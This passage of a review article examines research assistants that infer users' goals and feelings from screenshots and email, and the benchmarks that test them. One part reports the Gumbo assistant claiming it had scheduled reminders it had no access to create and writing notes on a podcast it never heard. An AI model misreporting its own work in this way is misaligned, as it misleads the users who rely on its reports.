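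Gemini extracts operations from each transcript. For one author, an operation was browsing YouTube search results for classical music. Operations collect in a buffer until there are enough of them or the user stops for a while, and the model then divides them into actions wherever the user's intention seems to change. Changing programs doesn't necessarily end an action. When the same author messaged a friend about football, searched for "Gareth Bale retirement" and read Bale's biography on Wikipedia, Tempo treated all three as a single action, following up a conversation about football.

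Ordinary code then compares the times of the actions and links those that followed one another, overlapped, or came from the same buffer. It would link the morning's work on the funding proposal to the chat with Priya. The prompt for the next level instructs the model to treat closeness in time as weak evidence. Some participants in the field trial still found unrelated activities grouped under one striving because they had happened at about the same time.

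The model forms activities by looking for two or three actions, possibly days apart, that seem to share a motive. It compares each candidate activity with those already stored, then matches it to one of them, rewrites an old description, merges activities, or creates a new activity. An activity remains provisional until it recurs in several batches.

For the striving level, the model reads the activities, the existing strivings and the user's self-description, and proposes changes. In response to a further prompt, it criticises the result against 21 checks. One check is whether the user could ever complete the goal, which would make it a project rather than a striving. Each round takes five to ten minutes, and the user can correct the results later.

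### From a dinner order to life abroad

Over several days, the author who had searched for classical music watched performances on YouTube, ordered food through DoorDash, looked into health-monitoring services, and followed election news on iMessage. These descriptions of actions stay close to what the screen showed, apart from some assumptions about where one action ended and the next began.

Tempo combined the four actions into an activity it described as "managing homesickness and cultural identity" through food, news, music and family messages. This description adds a motive and a feeling. Someone who isn't homesick could do all the same things, such as ordering dinner because they are hungry or writing a paper with classical music on. The combination might suggest homesickness if the food, music and election all belonged to the author's home country, or if the self-description mentioned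 a move abroad. Tempo may have had such evidence, but the paper's list of the four actions doesn't include it.

Tempo went further in the striving, combining the homesickness activity with one about researching health monitoring for the author's family. It concluded that the author was dedicated to "preserving cultural identity and family connections while mitigating the isolation of life abroad". This turns a motive into a lasting commitment, and "isolation" describes the author's circumstances as well as their behaviour. If Tempo was wrong about the homesickness, the striving repeats the mistake in broader wording that makes it harder to notice.

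The prompts encourage this kind of ascent. The model must base each goal on observed behaviour, but it must also "push past task categories toward the underlying pursuit". It has to suggest what sort of person the user fears becoming, though a week of screenshots is unlikely to offer much evidence of that. Another check rejects the phrase "wants to" because it describes a wish, and requires the model to write what the user is actively doing. That fits Emmons's definition of a striving, but it makes a guess about someone's wishes read like a report of their conduct.

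Sapkota and colleagues ran the full version of Tempo and reduced versions of it on the same screenshots. For one participant, the version with neither the levels nor the self-description produced a statement about improving the feel of a game through play-testing. With the levels restored, the statement described a person building AI systems for interactive stories. The full system, which also had his answers to the questions, produced the statement that he was "asserting creative and technical agency" to establish a professional identity outside his formal studies. A stranger could probably confirm the play-testing by watching him work for an afternoon, but would have to ask him about the professional identity.

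### Where description becomes inference

A statement is still a description if someone could confirm it by looking at the saved screenshots. They could confirm that Overleaf and a recipe video were both open, but not that the user was distracted or homesick.

The prompts and samples in both papers suggest that inference begins slightly earlier than the papers say. In Shaikh and colleagues' system, the vision model's text already includes opinions about what the user is doing, and the sample describes a warning as "possibly due to a formatting issue". Yet the paper calls observations factual records and reserves inference for propositions. Sapkota and colleagues' prompt for extracting operations includes questions about whether each step was habitual or deliberate, and whether the user was stressed, rushed or relaxed. Yet they hold that operations simply record what happens on the screen and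 that intentions appear only at the level of actions. The model can answer "unclear" or leave the mood blank, but any other answer is a judgement about the user's state of mind, made before Tempo has grouped any steps together.

So even the first text involves a little inference. The largest inferences come when GUM turns an observation into a proposition and when Tempo turns actions into an activity, because the model then adds a habit, a need or a motive to explain what was recorded.

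Each system keeps material for checking its claims. GUM links a proposition to the observations that support it and stores the model's reasoning. The released software also gives each proposition a version number and an identifier that connects it to its revisions, so a user could see how "periodically views" turned into "regularly distracted". For screen activity, though, the linked observation is the vision model's text, not the image. If the vision model misread a name, the evidence would repeat the error. The reasoning is also less independent than it looks, because the same language model wrote it while reaching the conclusion.

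Tempo stores its four levels as a graph, a network of linked statements. A user can open a striving and trace it down to the activities, the actions and the screenshots, which would make a misread name easy to catch. Tempo can also record that an action hinders an activity instead of supporting it, so the graph can include contrary evidence. But a user can confirm from the screenshots only that the author watched the concerts and ordered the food. Any evidence of homesickness may be in the answers to the twelve questions, which don't appear in any screenshot.

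## Does the record help an assistant do what its user needs?

For everyday tasks such as finding a file or booking a table, an assistant can use a screen history in three ways, without needing to know how its user feels. It can fill in a fact the user left out of a request, such as which draft to send. It can recognise what the user is doing now, such as fixing a budget table that won't add up. It can also judge whether to offer help or keep quiet. The evidence is strongest for filling in facts. Models are less reliable at recognising the task, and tests of when to offer help are either small or based on simulated users.

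### Recovering a missing fact

*MemU-Bench* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI models 118 deliberately vague tasks on an Android phone, such as calling "the repairman my friend told me about" or deleting the paper the user read today and found too difficult. The missing phone number or title appears in one of 29 recorded histories, which run from 100 to 800 steps and cover more than 30 apps.

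These records are staged, not taken from anyone's real life. The researchers wrote the tasks and a rough outline of each session, and operators acted out the sessions on a simulated phone, adding stray taps and needless app switches for realism. The researchers also saved the phone's final state, so the assistant finds the messages, files and appointments the operator left.

Each model had to turn the history into a memory before it saw the request. In one condition it updated a running summary after every ten screenshots. In another it used AppMem, the researchers' own method, which organises the memory by app. The table gives the share of tasks each model completed, with an efficiency-weighted score in brackets.

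| Model | No history | Running summary | AppMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.7% (15.7) | 67.0% (57.6) | 73.7% (66.9) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.4% (16.4) | 40.7% (31.7) | 64.4% (54.5) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.8% (14.2) | 52.5% (45.3) | 55.1% (49.0) |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 13.6% (9.7) | 35.6% (29.3) | 52.5% (47.1) |

GPT-5.5 completed 28 tasks without a history, 79 with the summary and 87 with AppMem, so most of the benefit for this model came from having any record.

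AppMem writes an entry for each app the user opened during a stretch of ten screenshots. The entry records what the user did, details such as prices and names, the start and end times, and whether the user had finished. If the user later returns to something unfinished, AppMem merges the new entry into the old one. When a request arrives, the model picks the apps that seem relevant, reads only their entries and checks whether it has enough information. If not, it tries other apps, for up to three rounds. Replacing this procedure with a search for the three entries closest in meaning to the request lowered GPT-5.5's efficiency-weighted score from 66.9 to 50.5.

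AppMem's advantage over a summary appears mainly in long histories. On the shorter ones, GPT-5.5 completed only one more task with AppMem than with the summary. On histories of more than 700 screenshots, it completed 72.3% with AppMem and 57.5% with the summary. A model that summarises has to drop details before it is clear which ones the user will ask about. In one case the summary kept a person's name but not the phone number, so the assistant had to find the business card again before it could call. Computer History's ten-minute files carry the same risk, though they may lose less than a single summary that the model keeps rewriting.

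### Why completing the task doesn't prove recall

The phone in these tests still holds the messages and files, so an assistant with no memory can open one app after another until it finds the fact it needs. Liu and colleagues checked by hand how often something similar happened when Qwen3.5 used the summary. In 11.0% of all tasks, it succeeded even though the information it had retrieved did not include the needed fact. These tasks made up nearly a third of its successes. With AppMem, the figure was 2.5% of all tasks.

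The efficiency-weighted score, called SPL (success weighted by path length), gives less credit for wandering:

SPL = average over all tasks of [success × human steps / max(assistant's steps, human steps)]

A failed task scores 0. A completed task scores 1, or less if the assistant takes more steps than a person needs, with no bonus for taking fewer. For example, it scores 0.4 if a person needs 10 steps and the assistant takes 25. The score is only indirect evidence of memory, because an assistant can get full marks by guessing the right app first time, or lose marks by taking extra steps in the menus even though it remembers the number.

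The researchers also tested Qwen3.5 without any history but with the option to ask the user for rough clues. It completed 39.0% of the tasks, slightly more than with the summary, although it took more steps, and well below the 52.5% it reached with AppMem. The clues were deliberately vague, to imitate a user who has forgotten the details. A user who remembers discussing the draft with Priya could give a much better answer. The comparison doesn't include an assistant that has a history and can also ask, which is probably what a good product would offer.

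The scores also depend on the researchers having put every answer in the record, whereas a real history has gaps.

*StreamEmbed* (2026) uses newer models than those in the table to build a test of questions about recorded screen histories, such as when the user looked up an airline's size rules for a bicycle. Claude Opus 5.5 writes the questions from descriptions of the recordings, and GPT-6 Astra checks some of the answers. Opus 5.5 also discards any question that has a different answer in another recording. This makes the test fair to score but easier than real requests, in which a phrase like "the draft" may fit several files.

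### Recognising the task in progress

Researchers can use a database to check whether the assistant called the right number, but not what a person meant to do. A test of intention therefore depends on who supplied the "true" answer, which three recent benchmarks obtained in different ways.

For *GUIDE*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) recorded 54 novices thinking aloud as they worked on open-ended tasks, like designing a film poster, in programs such as Photoshop, PowerPoint and Excel. The 120 recordings total 67.5 hours. Gemini 2.5 Pro interpreted the narration and video to draft labels, which people then checked.

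The tested models saw 32 frames from each clip, without sound. For intentions, the clips averaged 25 seconds and the models chose among four options that included the right one, a list a real assistant wouldn't have. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 71.4%, compared with 25% for guessing.

The models were much worse at identifying when someone was struggling. Claude Sonnet 4.5 again came first, with 44.6%, when the models had to sort clips into nine states such as planning, exploring or debugging. The models recognised only 7% of the clips labelled as frustration, mostly mistaking it for normal work or trying out options. The frames look much the same whether someone who keeps pressing "undo" is stuck or comparing two designs.

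Yang and colleagues also tested whether models could tell when the user needed help. About 66% of these clips were labeled "help needed", so a program that always answered yes would be right about 66% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 69.8%, and most of the other models scored far below the always-yes program. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found only 9% of the cases where help was needed, although it was usually right when it answered yes.

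When Yang and colleagues told the models which state the user was in, GPT-4o's accuracy on this question rose from 49.7% to 87.8%. They take this as evidence that knowing more about the user improves help. But 415 of the 416 clips labelled as frustration were also cases where the user needed help, so knowing the state often reveals the answer. Telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 the user's state in the previous clip helped much less, raising its score on the nine states by one percentage point. The researchers did not give the models a long history, so their results mainly concern how well a model reads the current screen.

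### Several tasks and a lot of noise

*PIRA-Bench* (Chai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used longer sequences, averaging about 32 screenshots, in which people switch between tasks. A user might alternate between planning a weekend meal in a chat and reading course material. The assistant should then suggest booking the restaurant and summarising the material. The researchers inserted irrelevant screens into all 100 sequences. Some sequences contain only aimless browsing, and in those the assistant should suggest nothing.

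Here three outside annotators labeled each sequence. They looked at it alongside an invented profile of the user and wrote down what the user probably wanted next. The researchers kept any intention that at least two annotators named. Nobody asked the person who had used the device, so the test measures whether a model agrees with reasonable observers, who may share the same wrong assumption. For example, after a search for housing, the expected suggestion is an expensive home to buy if the profile describes a wealthy user and a cheap rental if it describes a student. But a wealthy user could be looking for a room for a daughter who is a student.

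The main score is F1, which combines precision, the share of the assistant's suggestions that were right, with recall, the share of the real needs that it found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a user has ten needs and the assistant makes eight suggestions, four of them right. Its precision is 0.5, its recall is 0.4 and its F1 is 0.44. An assistant can't get a high F1 by making only a few safe suggestions or by suggesting everything.

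GPT-5.2 had a recall of 83% but a precision of 32% when it saw only the last ten screenshots. Chai and colleagues then gave it a memory that tracked unfinished tasks and deleted abandoned ones, which raised its precision to 51% and its F1 from 0.41 to 0.55. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best F1 of any model, 0.57, while people taking the same test scored 0.94. When the researchers removed the irrelevant screens, GPT-5.2's precision reached 92%. With those screens included, it treated idle scrolling as a sign that the user wanted something.

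A separate score for restraint equals 1/(1 + ln(1 + *n*)), where *n* is the average number of suggestions the model makes for a sequence that calls for none. GPT-5.2's scores imply about eight unwanted suggestions per sequence without the memory and between two and three with it. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the number rose slightly with the memory, from about 1.8 to 2.3. So a memory can help an assistant keep track of real tasks without reducing its unwanted suggestions.

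### Asking people what they were doing

*Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) has the most direct labels of what users were trying to do. A smartphone manufacturer recorded 90 participants in the spring of 2024. Whenever a participant switched apps, a box appeared asking for a short description of what they were using the current app for. The company removed private details and rewrote the answers as brief task descriptions. The researchers added a large amount of model-generated data for training but tested only on data from the real participants. The labels cover immediate purposes, such as ordering a coffee, and the boxes may have changed how people used their phones.

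After training on this data, a small Qwen 2.5 model divided the stream of actions into the right segments every time. This task was easier than it sounds because the recorder had started a new segment at each app switch. The model's descriptions of the segments had an average similarity of 0.49 to the participants' own, on a measure where 1 means practically the same meaning. Most of the low-scoring descriptions that the researchers examined were too general or lacked details, and few were completely wrong. Without the training, GPT-4o scored 0.25 and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.32.

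The researchers then had models predict what the participant would do next from the 50 previous intentions, the time and a profile based on past behaviour. The trained models chose the right category about half the time. The trained Qwen model's accuracy fell from 50% to 8.5% when it was given a log of individual actions instead of described intentions. Turning the record into statements about purposes therefore helped, even though the statements were imprecise.

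In the last experiment, an assistant performed all the steps together: it interpreted the history, predicted the next intention and tried to carry it out on a simulated phone. The best version succeeded in 22.7% of cases. When the researchers replaced its prediction with the participant's stated intention, the same executing model succeeded in 47.6%.

In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (2026), a vision model describes each thing a person does on a computer, and the task is to predict the next action. This requires no judgement about the person's purposes, and ordinary computer use supplies plenty of examples. But the next action isn't always something the person needs help with. Someone writing a funding proposal may well open a news site next, and won't want an assistant to open it for them.

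All the models that Yang, Chai, Yan and their colleagues tested have successors, and current ones would probably score higher. But the labels came from outside annotators, so even a perfect score would only mean that a model agreed with those annotators.

### Judging when to offer help

An assistant can understand the task and still interrupt at a bad moment, offer unnecessary help, or fail to notice when the user needs it. *ProAgentBench* (2026) therefore separates deciding whether to help from choosing what to offer.

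*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026) reports how 15 professional programmers responded to unrequested suggestions over five days. They engaged with 52% of the suggestions that came at natural breaks, such as just after saving a finished set of changes, and dismissed 62% of those that came in the middle of a task. An assistant can detect such a break from the latest event, without weeks of history. A longer record could matter more for learning how preferences differ from person to person.

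*Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes a desktop assistant called Coco, built to learn such preferences. Its observer is a small model that can run on the user's computer. The observer receives new screenshots, the user's clicks and typing, notes on recent activity, and stored propositions produced with GUM, which Gumbo also uses. It records what the user is doing and their likely goal, then decides whether to offer help. If it does, a small pop-up describes the offer and includes a button to accept it.

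Accepting the pop-up counts as evidence that the decision to show it was right, while dismissing or ignoring it counts as evidence against that decision. If Coco learned only from these reactions, it could avoid mistakes by never offering anything. So the model also searches its past notes for signs of a need it missed, such as the user repeating the same operation or turning to ChatGPT, and marks an earlier moment when Coco should have offered help. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that these are possible needs, not confirmed preferences. Even a click shows only that the offer attracted the user, not that it was good for them.

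The model rewrites its mistaken notes to fit the corrected decisions. Coco learns from these examples either by adding rules to the observer's instructions or by training a small set of extra weights in the model. The rules became more specific during one author's week with Coco. By the second day, Coco treated a visible "TODO" as a cue to help. By the fifth, it helped when the author was filling one in and stayed silent when the author was only scrolling through the document.

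### Simulated users

To test the method without collecting private recordings, the researchers built OSWorld-Persona from 108 existing recordings of computer tasks. They invented four personas, including one who likes to hand over repetitive work and one who wants help only when stuck. They used another model, Kimi K2.6, to label whether each persona would want help at a given moment. They kept a label only if two further runs produced the same one, and people reviewed the cases labeled "yes".

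The results are macro F1 scores, which here are averages of the F1 scores for four personas. Three small models (two versions of Qwen 3.5 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni) scored between 0.12 and 0.19 before adaptation, and between 0.35 and 0.48 with the better learning method for each. The accumulated record of activity helped all three, but by varying amounts. Without it, the best score fell from 0.48 to 0.39, while the other two models, using the same learning method, lost less than 0.04.

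A program that offered help at every moment would have a macro F1 of 0.44, calculated from the number of "yes" labels for each persona. That is higher than two of the three adapted models, but the constant offers would be unbearable. F1 doesn't count the moments when a program correctly stays silent, so the rate of false alarms matters too. The best adapted model offered help in about 25% of the moments when the persona didn't want it, up from 5% before adaptation.

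Coco improved mostly by learning to offer help to the two personas who want a lot of it. Its scores for them rose from 0.04 to 0.52 and from 0.14 to 0.81. Its score for the persona who wants help only when stuck stayed at 0.39, and its score for the other reserved persona rose only from 0.18 to 0.21.

Tests with simulated users are easy to repeat and can show that a method can learn a consistent rule from examples. They don't establish that real people's wishes follow such rules, because here one model was predicting another model's idea of a person. *An Empirical Study of Proactive Coding Assistants in Real-World Software Development* (2026) uses records of real programming for its benchmark, whereas an earlier benchmark relied on simulated activity.

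### Ten people for a week

Shao and colleagues also had ten participants use Coco for a week during ordinary computer use, with the smaller Qwen model as the observer. A thumbs-up counted as a correct offer, a thumbs-down or an unopened suggestion as a false alarm, and a request for help while Coco was silent as a missed need. The average F1 rose from 0.199 to 0.515. On the first day, F1 was zero for six participants because Coco had made no suggestion they found helpful, but all six later received suggestions they found helpful.

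This score can rise without any improvement in Coco's timing, because it includes a missed need only if the user asks for help. If someone likes five suggestions, dismisses five and makes ten requests of their own, the F1 is 0.40. If the same person gets tired of asking and makes only two requests, it rises to 0.59. The researchers note that they may have undercounted missed needs. They also had no comparison group using a version of Coco that didn't adapt, so some of the increase could come from people getting used to the assistant.

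People adapt to an assistant too. Coco suggested quiz questions to one participant who was studying new material. She liked the idea and kept using them, and over the following days Coco got better at offering them at the right time. That was probably good for her, but Coco's own suggestion had helped create the preference it learned.

In the trial, the whole loop worked on real computers, and the ten participants' reactions became more favourable within a week. But the trial was too small to estimate how much others would benefit and too short to tell whether the improvement lasts. The score measures whether participants welcomed the offers, not whether they finished sooner or did better work.

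## How accurate are the conclusions drawn about a person's life and aims?

In the main trials, people judged roughly three-quarters to four-fifths of GUM's and Tempo's statements about them to be true. Hardly anyone else could judge a claim like "managing homesickness", but people are biased about descriptions of themselves, and these trials had only 18, 5 and 14 participants. Studies that compare screen records with something other than the person's agreement are mostly larger, and their results are more modest.

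### Two hundred emails each

Shaikh and colleagues first tested GUM on email because an inbox mixes plenty of information about its owner with plenty of irrelevant material. Eighteen people exported the last 200 messages from their main Gmail inbox, leaving out promotions and social notifications, and GUM processed the messages in order. Each person then marked ten of GUM's propositions about them as true or false, along with ten from each of two simpler versions of the system. The propositions included a guess, based on emails about airline points, that one participant travelled often, and a guess that another was annoyed by notifications from Academia.edu.

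On average, participants marked 76% of the full system's propositions as true. The share of true propositions in a person's whole GUM may differ, because the researchers deliberately sampled across the range of confidence scores.

An assistant could cope with a fair number of false propositions if their confidence scores were low. Shaikh and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Suppose a system makes two statements about the person with the funding proposal:

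- "Writes funding proposals", confidence 0.9, true: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01
- "Is a close colleague of Priya", confidence 0.7, false: (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49

The Brier score is the average of the two, 0.25. Lower scores are better, and a system that gave every statement a confidence of 0.5 would also get 0.25.

The full GUM system had a Brier score of 0.17, where lower is better. A version that revised its propositions without first searching for related older ones was nearly as accurate, at 73%, but had a Brier score of 0.36. The simplest version, which neither searched nor revised, was 74% accurate and gave no confidence scores. The extra steps therefore improved accuracy only slightly but made the confidence scores much more useful. Participants also preferred the full system's propositions in direct comparisons.

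Shaikh and colleagues call GUM well calibrated. Every proposition with the maximum confidence was true, and most of the error came from scores that were too low, which is the safer direction. Still, 0.17 is less impressive than it sounds. A program that gave every one of these propositions a confidence of 0.76 would have scored about 0.18 without telling a single true statement from a false one. (It would have needed to know the 76% in advance.)

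### Five days with Gumbo

The researchers then studied screen activity instead of email. Five people installed Gumbo, the assistant built on GUM, on their own computers for five days. It built its user model silently for the first 24 hours, then made suggestions for four days. The university's ethics board had limited the trial to five people in case Gumbo's mistakes caused harm. All five knew the researchers directly or through an acquaintance, and one said they would never have installed the program without knowing and trusting its author.

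The participants judged 79% of the sampled propositions to be true, about the same as with email, but the Brier score was worse, at 0.28. The paper again attributes the error to low confidence, so an assistant that ignored GUM's less confident propositions would have discarded many true ones. The paper also describes this result as calibrated, although answering 0.5 every time would have scored slightly better.

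GUM identified plain facts, such as one participant's employer and another's field of research, and the participants found these propositions unremarkable. They could usually name the file or website each one had come from, but had more difficulty working out the source of GUM's judgements about their abilities and feelings.

Participants rated a quarter of Gumbo's suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7. One was a plan for moving across the country that accounted for the participant's budget, roommate and moving date, even though half of the conversation with the roommate wasn't in English. Another participant usually starts a new idea with a bare outline in Overleaf, and Gumbo produced one in that format without being asked. A simpler success was a guide to turning on Gmail notifications, which the participant had never managed to do.

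About a fifth of the suggestions (20.69%) were reasonable but failed when Gumbo tried to carry them out. It reported that it had scheduled reminders for a participant who wanted to watch a basketball game during work, but it had no access to the computer's notifications. It also produced notes on a podcast it had never listened to. The participant thought the connections it drew to their research were "total garbage", but the notes prompted them to listen to the podcast after long putting it off, and then to work for hours. Other suggestions came too late, when the participant had finished or nearly finished the task.

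These failures are weak evidence against the user model, which had correctly identified the game and the podcast as relevant. A suggestion may also be useful even if the belief behind it is wrong. One participant would have preferred Gumbo to ask before acting on its less confident guesses, but said that the guesses had led to useful suggestions. Two of the five participants wanted to keep using the system afterwards.

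### Correct but unwelcome

GUM generated propositions that one participant was struggling to fix bugs, that another might be stressed by unread email, and that a third was unhappy at work. The participants marked all of these as correct. Two participants found such statements funny and gave them little weight. The participant struggling with bugs felt judged, while the one with unread email felt "so validated". A fourth participant would have hidden all statements about ability, "Even if they were true!", and kept only the suggestions.

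The email study had produced milder cases. GUM inferred from a series of delivery receipts that someone valued convenience and was willing to pay for it. One participant said such statements weren't wrong, but that it felt "kind of weird" to see them in writing.

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, studied these reactions more systematically. They adapted GUM's method to people's past conversations with ChatGPT and had 18 regular users review 215 inferences about themselves. The users were more curious than distressed, even though the software selected inferences it had scored as more sensitive. But most found at least one that made them uncomfortable. Some of these inferences misrepresented them, while others were accurate but users wanted them hidden or didn't think the system needed them. A developer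 who only improves accuracy will reduce complaints about misrepresentation but may increase complaints about accurate inferences.

### From what people do to what matters to them

Tempo's claims about the strivings behind a person's activities are harder to check. Sapkota and colleagues recruited 19 people, and 14 completed the study with enough data to analyse. Tempo and two reduced versions processed the same week of screenshots on each person's MacBook. Participants first saw the results at the end of the week, when they rated each striving without knowing which version had produced it.

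| Version | Strivings rated accurate | Average number per person | "Reflects what matters to me" (−3 to +3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Tempo | 80% | 4.9 | 0.57 |
| Without the self-description | 79% | 6.1 | 0.79 |
| Without the self-description or the levels | 79% | 6.6 | 0.07 |

Accuracy was practically the same in all three versions. The test was lenient, because a striving passed if the participant agreed at least slightly that it described "something I actually do or try to do". A striving could therefore pass even if it named the wrong motive for the right activity.

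The last column shows how far participants agreed that each set of strivings, as a whole, reflected what mattered to them and not just what they happened to do. Without Tempo's levels, the average was close to zero, which means neither agreement nor disagreement. One participant said many of these strivings were about things like using a terminal or watching YouTube. The levels seem to have removed much of this, but even the better averages are below 1, which stood for slight agreement.

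The self-description also raised the share of strivings that fitted the person's current priorities from 73% to 87%. But six of its twelve questions ask what matters most to the person or concerns them most, and people then rated whether a striving "captures something that currently matters to me". Part of the improvement may therefore come from Tempo rewording people's own answers. The trial can't show how much, because it didn't include a version that used only the answers, without screenshots.

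The answers could also mislead. One participant objected, "I am not pivoting to a career as a software engineer." Another thought that Tempo had relied too heavily on the questionnaire when interpreting mundane actions.

Both benefits are probably real, but the study included only 14 people, so their sizes are uncertain and either could be very small. On the seven-point scales, the self-description raised the combined rating of individual strivings by 0.29 points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.57), and the levels raised the combined rating of the whole set by 0.72 points (interval 0.10 to 1.34).

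*Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), from a related Stanford project, directly compared claims about motives with plain facts. Its system combines a day's observations into claims about motives, then combines those claims across days. Nine people recorded their screens for at least four days and gave 174 ratings to statements from this system and from GUM. A typical GUM statement was that a participant used a particular timer website when working. The new system stated that the same man's use of productivity tools signalled an intention to work, but that he often turned to them only after tasks had piled up.

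Participants thought the new statements revealed much more about who they were, with an average rating of 1.17 against −0.37 for GUM on a scale from −3 to +3. The new statements scored lower on accuracy, at 1.30 against 1.72. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the extra depth did not reduce accuracy, because the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). But with nine participants, the result is also consistent with a real loss of accuracy, and some loss would be expected when a system guesses at motives.

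The guesses may be worth the risk for some purposes. In a second trial, 12 other people rated the actions proposed by an agent that used these motives as better at meeting their underlying needs than those proposed by an agent given information only about the task (4.60 against 3.84 out of 7). They rated the two agents' proposals as equally useful in the short term.

One of the mistakes in this trial involved a participant who often cooked with friends. The system correctly identified that this took time from his research, but it presented the conflict as harmful. He briefly wondered whether he had a problem, then decided he didn't. Screenshots couldn't show whether he cooked too much, because that depends on how much he values cooking, friends and research.

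### Why people agree with descriptions of themselves

People readily accept vague, general descriptions of their personality as specific to them. Psychologists call this the Barnum effect, or the Forer effect, and *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) dates its discovery to 1949. The effect helps horoscopes seem accurate. One participant in the email study meant it as praise when they suggested that people should use GUM "instead of asking for zodiac signs".

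In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) tested how readily people believe made-up predictions attributed to AI. They had 238 people fill in questionnaires and play a simulated investment game, then showed them invented predictions about their own investing that they said came from an AI system, astrology and personality psychology. For people who received favourable predictions, the baseline rating of the AI's validity was 5.10 out of 7. Unfavourable predictions scored 1.19 points lower. They found no evidence that more analytical thinkers were harder to convince.

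Several statements from the Stanford trials could benefit from the same effect. GUM described one person as aware that investments can lose money. Zhao and colleagues' system described a student who wanted to engage deeply with academic material but relied on AI when short of time, which must be true of many students. Participants in GUM's email study also rated its propositions 6.47 out of 7 for accuracy on average, which is generous given that they had judged about one in four to be false.

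Several participants in Sapkota and colleagues' study accepted a striving without looking at the evidence because they found it validating. One participant exclaimed of a striving about finding purpose in civic work, "How the hell did it even know this". Tempo may have based that striving partly on the questionnaire.

The Barnum effect can't explain all of the agreement. A made-up profile would rarely get someone's employer right, and people are less inclined to accept unflattering statements, so a participant's agreement that they were unhappy at work is stronger evidence. The effect is most likely to inflate the ratings of broad, sympathetic claims about motives, which also have the least other evidence behind them. A simple control would be to mix in statements about a different participant and measure how many of those people accept. If a graduate student accepted 60% of another graduate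 student's strivings, an accuracy of 80% would be much less impressive. The Stanford trials compared only statements based on each person's own data.

### Work, holidays and life away from the screen

All of these trials used people willing to let research software record their screens or read their email. Most participants in the email study came from the researchers' own university, and the Tempo trial recruited by word of mouth and through the university's internal channels. Academic work leaves an unusually full record in papers, comments and messages to advisers. A nurse or a builder might spend the most important hours of the day away from a computer, and the same software would have much less evidence to use.

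Even for these participants, the strivings Tempo inferred over-represented work. People told Sapkota and colleagues that relationships, health and other parts of life offline were central to their goals, but little of this had appeared on the screen. One said that understanding his or her goals would require knowing about the time "before I started using this laptop". Gumbo's participants noticed a similar gap in the record whenever they used their phones.

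The record was also short. Sapkota and colleagues required at least 500 usable screenshots per person, which they equate to about an hour of active screen time. At that rate, the median participant's 1,498 screenshots cover about three hours, and Tempo used them to describe pursuits that were supposed to last for years. Participants did say the strivings were characteristic of their lives, but nobody has checked whether Tempo would produce the same ones a month later. Zhao and colleagues' trial suggests it might not. One student was recorded during spring break, and she said the resulting statements described who she was "at that moment" and not how she saw herself.

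Recording can also change what people do. During Tempo's week-long trial, one participant worked harder than usual, another suppressed distractions and a third blocked WhatsApp. A striving based on that week could accurately describe their behaviour during the trial without reflecting how they usually live. For some people the effect wore off within days as they forgot the software was running, so a longer trial would probably give a more accurate picture.

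### Tests that don't rely on agreement

Accuracy can also be measured by comparing predictions with a person's later behaviour, instead of asking for the person's opinion. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* trained models on a month of phone use by 20 people, about 1,800 hours of screen time. Each model predicted the next several things a person would do, and a second AI model scored the prediction from 0 to 1 for its similarity to what happened. The score was 0.5 or more for 17.1% of all predictions and for 26% of the ones the model was most confident about.

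These percentages aren't comparable with the 79% for Gumbo. A person might do any of thousands of things next, so being roughly right one time in six is an achievement. Someone who follows cricket may still open their email next, so a correct conclusion about their interests won't always predict their next action. But the result does show how much of a person's behaviour software still can't predict after a month of observation.

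The largest collections of real screen histories come from the Human Screenome Project, a Stanford research programme that takes a screenshot every five seconds while a volunteer's phone is in use. *Daily Affect Fluctuations in Phone Screen Content Predict Anxiety and Depressive Symptoms* (Kelly, Chi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 111 million screenshots from 145 adults, collected over up to a year. An image model scored how positive or negative, and how calm or exciting, each screen looked. Participants filled in standard questionnaires about anxiety and depression every two weeks.

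When a person's screen was more negative than usual for that person, they tended to report more symptoms of depression on the next questionnaire. But people whose screens were generally more negative than other people's were not detectably more depressed. A system that saw one user reading a lot of grim news would therefore have no good reason to conclude that the user was depressed. It would have slightly more reason if the user had recently started doing so. (The estimate for differences between people was very imprecise, so the study doesn't rule out a link.)

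The pattern within each person also varied widely from one person to another. The average effect was −0.36 points on the 60-point depression scale, with a standard deviation of 1.74 across individuals. If individual effects follow a bell curve, as this type of analysis assumes, about four people in ten would show the opposite pattern, with fewer symptoms when their screens were gloomier.

*Person-Specific Analyses of Smartphone Use and Mental Health* (Cerit, Lee and colleagues, 2025) had already reported such differences in five women from the same project. Each woman contributed about a year of screenshots and 20 to 27 questionnaires. For each one, the researchers looked for the combination of phone habits that best matched changes in her mental health. Frequent, quick phone checks went with less anxiety but also less happiness for one woman. Long sessions went with more depression for another,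 as did time on social apps for a third.

The correlations between phone use and mental health were very high in four of the women, from 0.82 to 0.92, partly because the method searches for the best match between six measures of phone use and five of mental health, with few questionnaires to constrain it. The fifth woman's correlation was 0.78 and not statistically significant. Cerit and colleagues didn't test whether a pattern found in one part of the year would hold in the next.

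A study from outside Stanford, *Predicting Momentary Suicidal Ideation From Smartphone Screenshots Using Vision-Language Models* (Jacobucci, Shao and colleagues, 2026), did make that kind of test. It followed adults who had recently had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, and analysed data from 70 of them. For 28 days, one app took a screenshot every five seconds of phone use, and another asked participants up to six times a day whether they were having suicidal thoughts at that moment. The researchers trained models on the first 70% of each person's answers, together with the screenshots from the two hours before each answer, and tested them on the rest.

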